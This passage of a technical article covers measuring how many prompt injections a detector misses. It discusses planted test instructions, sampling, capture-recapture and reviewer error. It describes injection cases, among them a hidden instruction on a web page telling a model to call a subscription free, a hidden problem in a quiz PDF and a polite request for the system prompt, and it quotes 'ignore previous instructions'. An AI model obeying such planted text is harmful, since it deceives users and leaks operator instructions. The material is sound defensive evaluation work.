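Munirathinam's paper shows how much the choice of planted instructions matters. Prompt-shield combines keyword patterns with two newer detectors, one that compares text with known attacks and one that looks for sudden changes in writing style. The combination had a perfect F1 score on a set of 80 documents, 30 of them with injections, but the paper acknowledges that Munirathinam built the set knowing what the detectors measure.

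He then made 50 new business documents, such as emails, meeting notes and wiki pages, and planted paraphrased instructions in 30 of them. The combination caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The style detector alone caught none. Its original test used commands in capital letters surrounded by calm business prose, while the new instructions had the same tone as the text around them. One politely asked for the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) so that an auditor could check it.

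The results varied greatly by type of attack. The exact 95% intervals below treat every plant as independent:

| Type of attack | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| Changing the model's role | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| Misusing tools | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| Overriding instructions | 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| Extracting the system prompt | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
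| All | 22 of 30 | 73% | 54% to 88% |

Six plants are far too few to measure recall for one type. The interval for 1 of 6 ranges from useless to mediocre recall, and it overlaps with the interval for 6 of 6. Still, the differences between types are unlikely to be due to chance. If the eight misses had been spread at random among the 30 plants, the probability that all of them would fall in just two of the five types would be less than one in a thousand.

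But the types may not be the cause. Munirathinam made the 30 plants from eight templates, an average of fewer than two templates per type. The detector may have missed five attempts to extract the system prompt because it can't recognize one particular phrasing. The intervals don't account for this, because they cover only the random variation from drawing 30 independent plants.

### A thousand plants from ten templates

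Kaur's correction for shared templates also applies to plants. The effective sample size is the number of plants divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of plants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, defined as the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between templates. If ρ is 0, the template makes no difference and every plant counts in full. If ρ is 1, the detector catches either all or none of the plants from each template, so each template counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains this last case for groups of related test questions.

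Dividing the number of plants by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent plants. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect. For 1,000 plants split evenly among ten templates with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The plants are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the interval is about 5.5 times as wide as the usual calculation gives.

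Making more plants from the same templates hardly helps. With ten templates and ρ = 0.3, even a million plants would be worth no more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33. More templates help a lot. Each row below has 1,000 plants and the same correlation:

| Templates | Plants per template | Effective sample size | 95% lower bound on recall with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 20 | 149 | 98.0% |
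| 100 | 10 | 270 | 98.9% |
| 500 | 2 | 769 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, but similar correlations occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. For Munirathinam's 30 plants, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the effective sample size to about 13, and an approximate interval for overall recall would be 46% to 90%.

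Testers can estimate ρ from their own results if the detector misses some plants. If it catches all of them, the results have no variation to analyse, and a cautious tester would count templates instead of plants. Ten templates with no misses give a lower bound of 74% on recall, however many plants each template produced.

Another approach is to calculate recall for each template and base the interval on how much these figures vary. This is also unreliable with few templates. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that standard errors calculated this way are too small with fewer than about 50 groups (here, templates). With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

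If testers insert 20 different instructions in the same document, the results may still be correlated. The simplest solution is to use each instruction and each document only once. Shared templates cause less trouble when testers compare two detectors on the same plants, since the easy and hard phrasings are the same for both.

### Attack sources missing from the training data

Even a thousand separately written planted instructions can give a misleading result if they come from the same source as the detector's training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included hidden instructions in emails and tool outputs, but also direct requests for harmful content and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The detectors were linear probes on a language model's hidden states.

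In the standard test, Fomin trained a probe on part of every dataset and tested it on the rest. A random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, he trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The figure fell to 91.2%. With three other language models, the drop from the first test to the second was 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

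The change in miss rates was more dramatic. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password, contains only attacks. A probe trained on part of Mosscap missed 0.5% of its test prompts, while a probe that had never seen the dataset missed 20.6% of a sample from it. False alarms increased too. On emails from Enron, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. (In both cases, the two tests used different samples from the dataset.)

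Recall also varied widely between the datasets left out of training. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool outputs, but only 71.4% of those in LLMail-Inject, which come from an email hacking challenge. A similar probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An average over datasets would therefore predict recall on a new source poorly.

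Fomin suggests that probes partly learn to recognize datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify a prompt correctly from the dataset's style alone. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from up to 96.6% of the time. But removing the shortcuts he identified barely changed the results, so he does not claim that such shortcuts explain the whole gap.

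Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the detector for each dataset, so normally only its developer can do it. An outside tester can instead use attacks that appeared after the detector's release. BrowseSafe++ dates each injection for this purpose. Fomin also warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures changes between existing datasets, not the response of an attacker who is trying to evade the detector. A later section covers such attackers.

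### Weighting the results to match real traffic

Testers usually plant far more instructions in long documents than ordinary traffic would justify, because they need enough of them to measure recall there. To get an overall figure, they have to weight each group of inputs:

overall recall = the sum over groups of (share of attacks in the group × recall in the group).

Here is a made-up example, with the detector's threshold set separately for each group so that it flags 1% of harmless inputs:

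| Inputs | Average length in tokens | Share of inputs | Share of all tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 80% | 11% | 95% |
| Medium | 10,000 | 15% | 21% | 85% |
| Long | 100,000 | 5% | 68% | 50% |

If the testers used 200 planted instructions in each group and pooled the results, recall would be 77%. If every input is equally likely to contain an attack, each group should be weighted by its share of inputs, and recall is 91%. If every passage of text is equally likely to contain one, each group should be weighted by its share of tokens, and recall is 62%. If attackers always choose long documents, recall is 50%.

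With 200 independent plants per group, the sampling error is about 3 points either way for the 91% figure and 5 points for the 62% figure. The choice of weights matters much more, but the confidence interval is calculated as if the weights were known. An operator can measure how its traffic divides between these groups, but it usually doesn't know how attacks divide between them.

The same problem arises with sources. At the rates given earlier, about one resume in 97 and one web page in 124,000 contain a hidden prompt. An agent that read equal numbers of both would encounter more than a thousand injected resumes for every injected web page. If the tester weighted recall by traffic, the two sources would count equally, even though the real miss rate would depend almost entirely on recall on resumes.

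Because the weights are so uncertain, a report needs to give recall for each group and state the weights used to calculate any overall figure. The overall false positive rate is easier to calculate because nearly all traffic is harmless, so each group's share of traffic is the right weight.

### Whether plants resemble real attacks

Weighting can correct for the mix of lengths and sources, but only if the plants in each group are about as easy to detect as the real attacks in that group. Kaur's basic requirements for any safety evaluation include a similar condition, that the test inputs represent what the system will meet in use. If the plants are easier or harder to detect than real attacks, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

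Recall measured on planted instructions can be too high or too low. Plants may be too easy to detect if the editing leaves traces or if they use famous phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They may be too hard to detect if testers work to disguise them while many real injections are crude pranks.

Testers can partly check whether planted instructions resemble real injections by mixing the two and seeing whether an analyst or a classifier can tell them apart. Fomin recommends this kind of classifier for checking how distinct datasets are. If the classifier separates the two groups easily, the plants differ from the real injections, though the difference may not affect the detector.

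The check needs repeating because attacks change. In BrowseSafe++, injections that try to change the model's role rose from 21% to 35% of distinct injections between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. During 2026, Chen and colleagues found 133 new combinations of attack type, position and goal.

The comparison is also limited because the real injections available for it are mostly ones that some detector, search phrase or person has already found. Those that everyone missed may look quite different, and testers can't copy them because nobody has seen them.

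## Finding rare misses with fewer labels

When injections are rare, a random sample of the unflagged set will probably contain none. Two families of methods are designed to get more information from the same amount of reading. One uses a score to choose which unflagged items people read. The other runs a second detector on the same traffic and estimates the number of misses from the overlap between the two detectors' catches.

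### Dividing the labels by score

In stratified sampling, analysts sort the items into groups called strata, draw a random sample from each, and scale each result up to the size of its stratum. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* (Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier project that estimated the percentage of female patients in a set of medical records. A random sample of 200 records left an uncertainty of 14 percentage points. The researchers then used clues such as pronouns to sort the records into probably male and probably female, and sampled 200 again, which reduced the uncertainty to 5 points.

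The best way to divide a fixed number of labels is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a share proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of items in the stratum and p is the share that contain an injection. When p is small, the square root is close to √p. A segment that is 100 times as likely to contain an injection should then have 10 times the chance of selection.

Take the earlier detector that found 200 injections and left 10 million segments unflagged. Suppose the analysts have time for 10,000 labels. They sort the unflagged segments into three score bands and guess how common injections are in each:

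| Score band | Segments | Guessed share injected | Guessed misses | Labels, random sample | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| Middle | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 990 | 4,980 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 0.0001% | 9 | 9,000 | 4,520 |

If the guesses are right, the random sample will contain 0.2 misses on average and the Neyman sample about 5.5. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 460 with the random sample to about 200 with the Neyman sample. A random sample would need about 52,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

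Nobody knows p in advance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers, because learning how much each stratum varies would take many labels. A small trial sample may not reveal this variation. Hochberg and colleagues (1998) sorted 45,820 entries from the *Federal Register*, a US government publication, into real documents and debris such as title pages. They read ten entries from each stratum and found no sorting errors. Taken literally, this meant that neither stratum varied and neither needed more labels. They therefore combined the trial results with their own prior guesses, which led them to read 15 entries from one stratum and 185 from the other. The uncertainty fell from 3,138 documents to 919. These 200 entries also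 contained no sorting errors, but the next 200 contained two.

With injections, almost every trial sample would come back empty, so the division of labels would rest mainly on the analysts' guesses.

### Weighting what the sample finds

When analysts sample segments at different rates, they have to weight each hit by one divided by that segment's chance of selection (the Horvitz-Thompson weight). In the example, analysts read 500 of the 10,000 segments in the high band, so each hit there counts as 20 misses. A hit in the middle band counts as 199, and one in the low band as 1,991.

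Suppose they find six injections in the high band, one in the middle and none in the low. The estimated number of misses is 6 × 20 + 199 = 319, and estimated recall is 200 / 519, or 39%. Finding one injection in the low band would add 1,991 to the estimated misses and reduce estimated recall to 8%.

The weights keep the estimated number of misses right on average even if the guesses are bad, though bad guesses make the estimate noisier. An item with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 when it is selected and as zero otherwise, which averages to one.

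Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual items, giving each its own probability of selection. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents a version that updates these probabilities as labels come in. It was tested on finding records in two databases that refer to the same thing, where non-matching pairs can outnumber matches by more than 3,000 to 1. It needed up to 83% fewer labels than other methods for the same accuracy. The theoretically optimal probabilities can be zero for some items, so a miss among those items would never be sampled. The method therefore mixes in some uniform sampling to give every item a chance of selection.

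Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, made the opposite choice for rare image categories. They sampled only from the highest-scoring images and needed up to ten times fewer labels. They acknowledge that this may undersample false negatives, but found that the gain in the estimate's precision outweighed the bias. That trade is reasonable for estimating the F1 score, as they did, but much harder to defend for estimating the miss rate, which directly measures false negatives.

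Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) reports that adding a risk score to the sampling weights yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per label. In simulation, weights proportional to the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with proportional weights, because the weights became so uneven that a handful of items dominated the estimate.

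Stratified sampling can also improve estimates of recall. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this in a simulated classification task with rare positive cases. Taking 60 random observations from each of ten strata, rather than sampling at random from the whole dataset, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 over 1,000 repetitions.

### Letting a model label everything

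A language model could label all 10 million segments, but its false alarms would far outnumber the real injections it found. If one segment in 100,000 contained an injection and the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless segments, about 99% of its detections would be false.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects for this. The model labels everything, and people label a random sample. The estimate is

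model's rate on all items + average of (human label − model label) in the sample.

The second term removes the model's bias, however bad the model is. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank language models on three benchmarks. With true labels for 5% of the data, the method's intervals had coverage of 89% to 95%. But labeling 5% of 10 million segments would require 500,000 labels.

With a smaller sample, the correction is about as noisy as an ordinary elusion estimate, because it depends on how many of the injections the model overlooked happen to be in the sample. Analysts would do better to check everything the model flags and sample the rest separately, which is stratified sampling by the model's verdict.

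### When misses have ordinary scores

Guided sampling saves labels only if the score helps locate the misses. Biswas found that injection detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly benign, rather than just below the threshold. Analysts who concentrated on segments just below the threshold would therefore be labeling the wrong ones.

Suppose reviewers label the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged segments and find 100 injections. They then read a random 10,000 of the other 9.99 million and find none. By the rule of three, up to about 3,000 misses could remain among the segments they didn't read. If the detector caught 200 injections, its recall can be no higher than 200 / 300, or 67%, but it could be as low as 200 / 3,300, or 6%.

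If the analysts had instead read 20,000 segments at random and found nothing, the upper bound would have been 1,500 misses, so recall would be at least 12%. Guided sampling is therefore a good way to show that a detector is bad, but it can be worse than random sampling for confirming that one works well. To get a tighter bound from the guided sample, the analysts would have to assume that low-scoring segments rarely contain injections, and the detector's own score is weak evidence for that.

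A misleading score can also make the estimate less accurate. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's tests on a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling with 50 labels was slightly less efficient than random sampling. Combining it with strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. On images of handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient with 100 labels.

The score that guides the sample can come from a system other than the detector under test. The language-model judge that Biswas tested missed most injected documents at its threshold, but it usually ranked them above harmless ones, so analysts could still use its score to choose what to read. At one second per segment, scoring 10 million segments would take about 2,800 hours of computing, which would probably cost less than having people read even a few tens of thousands more segments.

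### Estimating misses from overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can use two detectors in place of the two catches.

Suppose detector A catches 80 injections, detector B catches 60, and 48 of these are the same. If A is equally likely to catch an injection whether or not B catches it, then A's recall on B's catches is a fair estimate of its recall on all injections. That recall is 48 / 60, or 80%. Since A caught 80 injections, the total must be about 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general,

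N = A × B / both.

Together the detectors caught 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 injections, which leaves about 8 that both missed. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read the segments that both detectors let through.

A version by Chapman, (A + 1)(B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1, works better for small counts and still gives an answer when there is no overlap. Here it gives an estimated total of 99.8, with an approximate 95% interval of 92 to 108, so the number missed by both could be from 0 to 16.

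People have to confirm the catches first, because false alarms inflate the estimate by adding to A or B but rarely to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which examines the method on links within a computer-checked proof, works out the simplest case, where one list is complete and correct. The estimate is then the true number divided by the other list's precision, so a precision of 50% doubles it.

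### Detectors with the same blind spots

Now suppose that A and B still catch 80 and 60 injections, but 55 of these are caught by both. The estimate falls to 80 × 60 / 55, or about 87. The detectors have found 85 different injections, so they appear to have missed only 2. But there may still be 100 injections, of which both detectors missed 15. We can't tell this from the counts. The approximate 95% interval even narrows, to between 84 and 91, which excludes 100.

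Two detectors can produce this error even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder for every detector to catch. For example, a test set might contain 60 blunt injections, which each detector catches 90% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time, with the detectors' errors independent within each group. On average, each detector catches 58 injections and 49 are caught by both, so the estimate is 69 injections in total, with 2 missed by both detectors. Both actually miss 33. Estimating blunt and subtle attacks separately would solve the problem in principle, but the expected overlap on the subtle ones is only 0.4, so there would usually be no overlap to base an estimate on.

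Shared training data makes the problem worse, because developers of injection detectors draw on many of the same public datasets. Their detectors learn to recognize the same phrasings and tend to miss the same unfamiliar ones. Language models used as judges also share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate models.

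How much does correlation matter? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that also applies to detectors. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of injections that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

In the example with 100 injections, one detector misses 20% and the other misses 40%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same injection 8% of the time. For that figure to be 15%, the correlation between their misses has to be about 0.36.

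That is also the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family, using one type of linear probe to judge whether statements were true. For models from different families, it was 0.26. In the example, switching to a different family would reduce the number missed by both from 15 to 13 and raise the capture-recapture estimate from about 2 to between 3 and 4, which is still far too low. The correlation was similar for probes that read internal signals (0.28) and for the models' text answers (0.25).

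*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied defences against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get harmful answers. It found no pair of safeguards that was clearly more diverse than two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of what the safeguards had in common arose because some harmful requests were easier to get through than others.

A more cautious report would give a range of estimates for different amounts of dependence. One way to express dependence is the odds ratio, which compares the odds that A catches an injection that B caught with the odds that A catches one that B missed. The number missed by both is then the odds ratio × (caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / both. For the overlap of 55:

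| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Recall of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 7 | 87% |
| 6.6 | 15 | 80% |
| 10 | 23 | 74% |

Testers can estimate the odds ratio by running both detectors on planted instructions, because they can count the planted instructions that both detectors missed. This assumes that the two detectors' misses are as strongly associated on real attacks as on planted ones.

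### Adding a different kind of evidence

An experiment with agent logs suggests that a good second list is one that doesn't miss items for the same reasons as the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly interrupting the relays that carried two kinds of log. A third record came from the final state of the agent's environment, such as the changes the agent had made to a database. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, presumably because the same interruptions affected both logs.

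The third record was also incomplete, since it couldn't show actions that the agent later undid. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that were invisible in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before.

A second detector for injections could be trained on separate data or read another form of the same material. For example, a judge caught more of the BrowseSafe++ attacks when it read three text versions of each page. The agent's actions are an even more distinct source of evidence. If the agent forwards a mailbox to a stranger, an investigator can trace that action back to the injection, even if the text looked harmless to the detector.

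Biswas's results give some reason to think this could work. Among attacks that two production detectors missed, 39% to 44% succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. Success was therefore roughly unrelated to detection, as capture-recapture requires. The operator would have to replay flagged inputs in an isolated copy of the system with the detector switched off. Otherwise no blocked attack could succeed, and the two lists would never overlap.

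Using very different detectors can also lead to overestimating the number of misses, which is a safer mistake in a report on misses than underestimating it. If a keyword scanner catches mainly blunt attacks and a judge catches mainly subtle ones, they will overlap less than independent detectors would. With an overlap of 44 in the example, the estimate would be 109 injections instead of the actual 100, with 13 missed by both detectors instead of the actual 4.

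Reports from people can also serve as a second list. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This complete overlap gives a recall estimate of 100%, but if there were only ten reports, the 95% lower bound would be 74%. That bound also assumes that the employees reported a random selection of the incidents. Employees are more likely to report behaviour that is easy to notice, which a monitor is probably also more likely to flag.

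## Deciding what counts as a missed injection

All the estimates so far rely on a reviewer correctly deciding whether an item contains an injection. Reviewers make mistakes, and even careful ones can disagree because they define an injection differently. These problems matter most in the unflagged set, where injections are so rare that a few wrong labels can outnumber the real misses.

### What the reviewer has to read

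An input of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, which takes around five hours to read at 250 words per minute. Reading a sample of 2,399 such inputs would take one full-time reviewer about six years. Reviewers who keep finding nothing will probably start to skim, and they may then miss an injection that is only one sentence long. Short segments are quicker to read, but reviewers may not be able to tell from a segment alone who wrote it or what the user asked the agent to do. Testers can check how attentive reviewers are by mixing planted instructions into their reading, as airports do with X-ray images.

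Some injections are also invisible to people viewing the page. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants. Five were invisible to a human visitor, and the sixth was a visible note. The software that extracted the page's text dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image description, but the other four reached the model as ordinary text. A visitor saw a subscription price of £52, while the model also read an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

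A web page might have six malicious instructions in its HTML source, four in the text the model receives and one visible in a screenshot. If a detector caught three of the four that reached the model, its recall would be 75% measured against the model's text and 50% against the source. The first figure is more useful, because an instruction that never reaches the agent can't affect it. But reviewers should also see the rendered page so they can tell which text was hidden, since hiding text is a sign of bad intent.

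*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) also describes a court filing with a hidden instruction telling any AI model that read it to "aim to ensure remediation". According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned a year earlier that AI tools read a brief's full text layer, including words a human reader can't see.

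### Three possible definitions

Whether a text is a prompt injection depends on its author's purpose, which reviewers usually can't see, so they need a rule they can apply to the text itself. There are at least three candidates:

- **Any instruction addressed to an AI.** This is easy to apply because the reviewer doesn't need to know the user's task. But it includes harmless text, such as the guidance for AI systems in many llms.txt files, and leaves out attacks worded like a request to a colleague.
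- **Any instruction the user did not authorise.** This is closer to what operators care about, but it depends on the task. "Pay this account by Friday" is part of the job if the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, but not if the user only wanted a summary. Reviewers therefore need to see the user's request, even if the detector doesn't.
- **Only text that changes what the agent does.** This focuses on actual harm, but the same email could count as an injection for one model and not for another, or in one run and not in the next.

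*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. In a November 2026 experiment, Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem (solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0) and three odder requests. Both assistants solved the sixth problem and ignored the other requests. Neither added a sixth answer when given the version without invisible text.

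The hidden requests fit the definitions differently:

| Hidden text | Addressed to an AI | Not authorised | Changed the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify your provider and version | Yes | Yes | No |
| A request involving a cryptographic signature | Yes | Yes | No |
| An instruction borrowed from *The Shining* | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sixth algebra problem | No | Arguably | Yes |

Suppose a detector flags the three strange requests and misses the algebra problem. Its recall is 100% if we count only instructions addressed to an AI, 75% if we count all unauthorised instructions, and 0% if we count only text that changed the output.

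Whether the user authorised the sixth problem is debatable. Howard argues that the request covered the quiz, not every string that software could extract from the file, so the hidden text expanded the assignment. But the user asked for complete answers to the attached file, and Claude disclosed that the extra problem was not on the printed page. The answer was harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to add a harmful task. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment can't show how often this happens.

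The definition doesn't always affect recall this much. In Biswas's tests, the attacks that detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught, so recall would be similar whether we counted all attacks or only successful ones.

Authorisation is probably the best test for a miss rate, because the answer doesn't change when the operator updates the agent. Reviewers can count successful injections separately. They can also mark debatable items, so that the report can give recall with and without them. For the quiz, recall would be 75% with the debatable items and 100% without them.

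### How much reviewers disagree

People apply even an agreed definition inconsistently. The best evidence comes from document review. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, studied a senior archivist who had reviewed 401,960 emails from the office of a Virginia governor. At least two years later, he reread 2,798 of them without seeing his earlier decisions. The estimated overlap (the number of emails he selected both times divided by the number he selected at least once) was 80.6% for emails under a legal hold, 60.2% for archival records and 64.2% for restricted records.

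The archivist then did a third reading of the 901 emails he had classified differently in the first two, again without seeing his earlier decisions. For archival records, the published counts imply that his first review had a recall of about 70% if his second was correct. The same first review had a recall of 89% when the third reading settled the disagreements.

Different people tend to disagree even more. Grossman and Cormack write that when two competent teams review the same documents, each selects at most about 70% of those the other considers relevant. An excellent review could therefore score only 70% recall when measured against another team's labels. They conclude that recall figures are comparable only when measured against the same independent set of labels.

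Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness rather than honest differences in judgment. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) examined decisions that a supervising lawyer had reconsidered on appeal in the 2009 TREC Legal Track. Almost 90% of the lawyer's rulings were clearly right under the lawyer's own written guidelines, about 5% were arguable and about 5% were clearly wrong. But teams were supposed to appeal only obvious mistakes, so honest disagreement is probably more common among unappealed documents.

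Reviewers would probably agree more often about injections than about relevance, since many injections are obvious. But they could disagree about subtle injections as often as they do about relevance, and a detector is most likely to miss the subtle ones.

### A judge that is wrong once in a thousand

When a language-model judge labels the unflagged set, its false alarms can far outnumber the real injections. A judge that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless segments as injections will produce 100 false alarms for every 100,000 of them.

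Suppose a detector has caught 200 injections and left 10 million segments unflagged, 100 of which contain an injection. Its true recall is 200 / 300, or 67%. The judge reads all the unflagged segments and marks 90 of the 100 injections, along with about 10,000 harmless segments. If the operator counts every marked segment as a missed injection, recall appears to be 200 / 10,290, or about 2%.

There is a standard correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Let E be the true share of unflagged segments with an injection, s the share of injections that the judge recognizes (its sensitivity), and f its false positive rate. The share of segments it marks is then

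m = s × E + f × (1 − E).

Solving for E gives

E = (m − f) / (s − f).

The correction works reasonably well when injections are common. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% marks 250 of 10,000 unflagged resumes, E is 0.015 / 0.89, or about 1.7%. That is about 170 resumes, give or take 35 from random variation in the number of marks.

At one injection in 100,000 segments, m and f are nearly equal, and subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise. Suppose the judge reads a random 100,000 of the 10 million unflagged segments. It should mark about 101, but 90 or 112 would be unsurprising:

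| Segments marked | Estimated misses in 10 million | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1,112 | Impossible |
| 101 | 111 | 64% |
| 112 | 1,335 | 13% |

Negative estimates are usually replaced by zero, which would turn the first row into a recall of 100%.

The table also assumes that the operator knows f exactly. If testers measured it on 100,000 clean segments and saw 100 false alarms, the true rate could be between about 0.08% and 0.12%. That range could move the estimate by about 2,000 misses in either direction. Many checks use much smaller samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written peer reviews, tested a GPT-5.4 judge on 164 labelled pairs and then applied it to 65,704. The judge was wrong on 3 of the 94 negative pairs, so its false positive rate could be between about 0.7% and 9%. That uncertainty was less of a problem for the study's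 task, but it would make the correction useless for rare injections.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, meaning the judge can barely tell the two classes apart. In the example above, the denominator is 0.899, so the judge separates the classes well, and the correction fails because injections are too rare.

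An operator also cannot count on false alarms and misses cancelling out. In an example from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, a test has a sensitivity of 80% for a condition that affects 10% of people, and the errors cancel if the false positive rate is about 2.2%. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and one segment in 100,000 contains an injection, the errors cancel only if the judge raises one false alarm per million harmless segments.

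The correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same on all kinds of text. False positive rates can vary widely between kinds, so testers need to measure the judge's rate on the kind of text it will label.

### Reading the judge's marks again

People can read everything the judge marks instead of correcting for false alarms statistically. In the example, that is about 10,090 segments, which would take 84 hours at 30 seconds each. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will confirm the 90 real injections and reject the rest. The estimated recall is then 200 / 290, or 69%, close to the true 67%.

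The reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm just 1% of the harmless segments, they add 100 false misses, and measured recall falls to 51%. One remedy is to have two people read each segment and a third settle any disagreement. If each person has a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, only about three false misses remain. In practice, confusing segments will mislead several people, so the improvement will be smaller.

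The 2009 TREC Legal Track shows how much reviewers' mistakes can lower estimated recall. According to Cormack and Grossman, the best teams' estimated recall on four topics was below 20% in the draft results and about 80% in the final ones. The original reviewers had read a sample representing more than 700,000 irrelevant documents. They wrongly marked well under 1% of these as relevant, but the errors represented several thousand documents, nearly all of which counted as misses. When teams appealed, a supervising lawyer corrected most of the mistakes.

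Appeals can also bias the estimate. When reviewers wrongly rejected a document that every team had missed, no team had a reason to appeal, so some real misses probably stayed out of the count. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed having the expert check a random sample of all first decisions and using the error rates to adjust the estimate. TREC tried this in 2010. The organizers stopped showing the lawyers the teams' arguments so that appealed and unappealed documents would look alike. The share of successful appeals then fell from 78% to 38%.

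It's unclear which figure is closer to the truth. The arguments may have helped the lawyers notice passages they would otherwise have overlooked, or led them to change correct decisions. The same question arises if a reviewer sees a judge's explanation of why a segment is hostile. Testers could check whether explanations mislead reviewers by adding them to some segments known to be clean and counting how often reviewers agree that those segments are hostile.

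### When the judge misses what the detector missed

The judge's false alarms make the detector's recall look too low, because harmless text gets counted as missed injections. If the judge overlooks the same injections as the detector, recall looks too high, and the results don't show the error because those injections appear in neither the judge's list nor the detector's.

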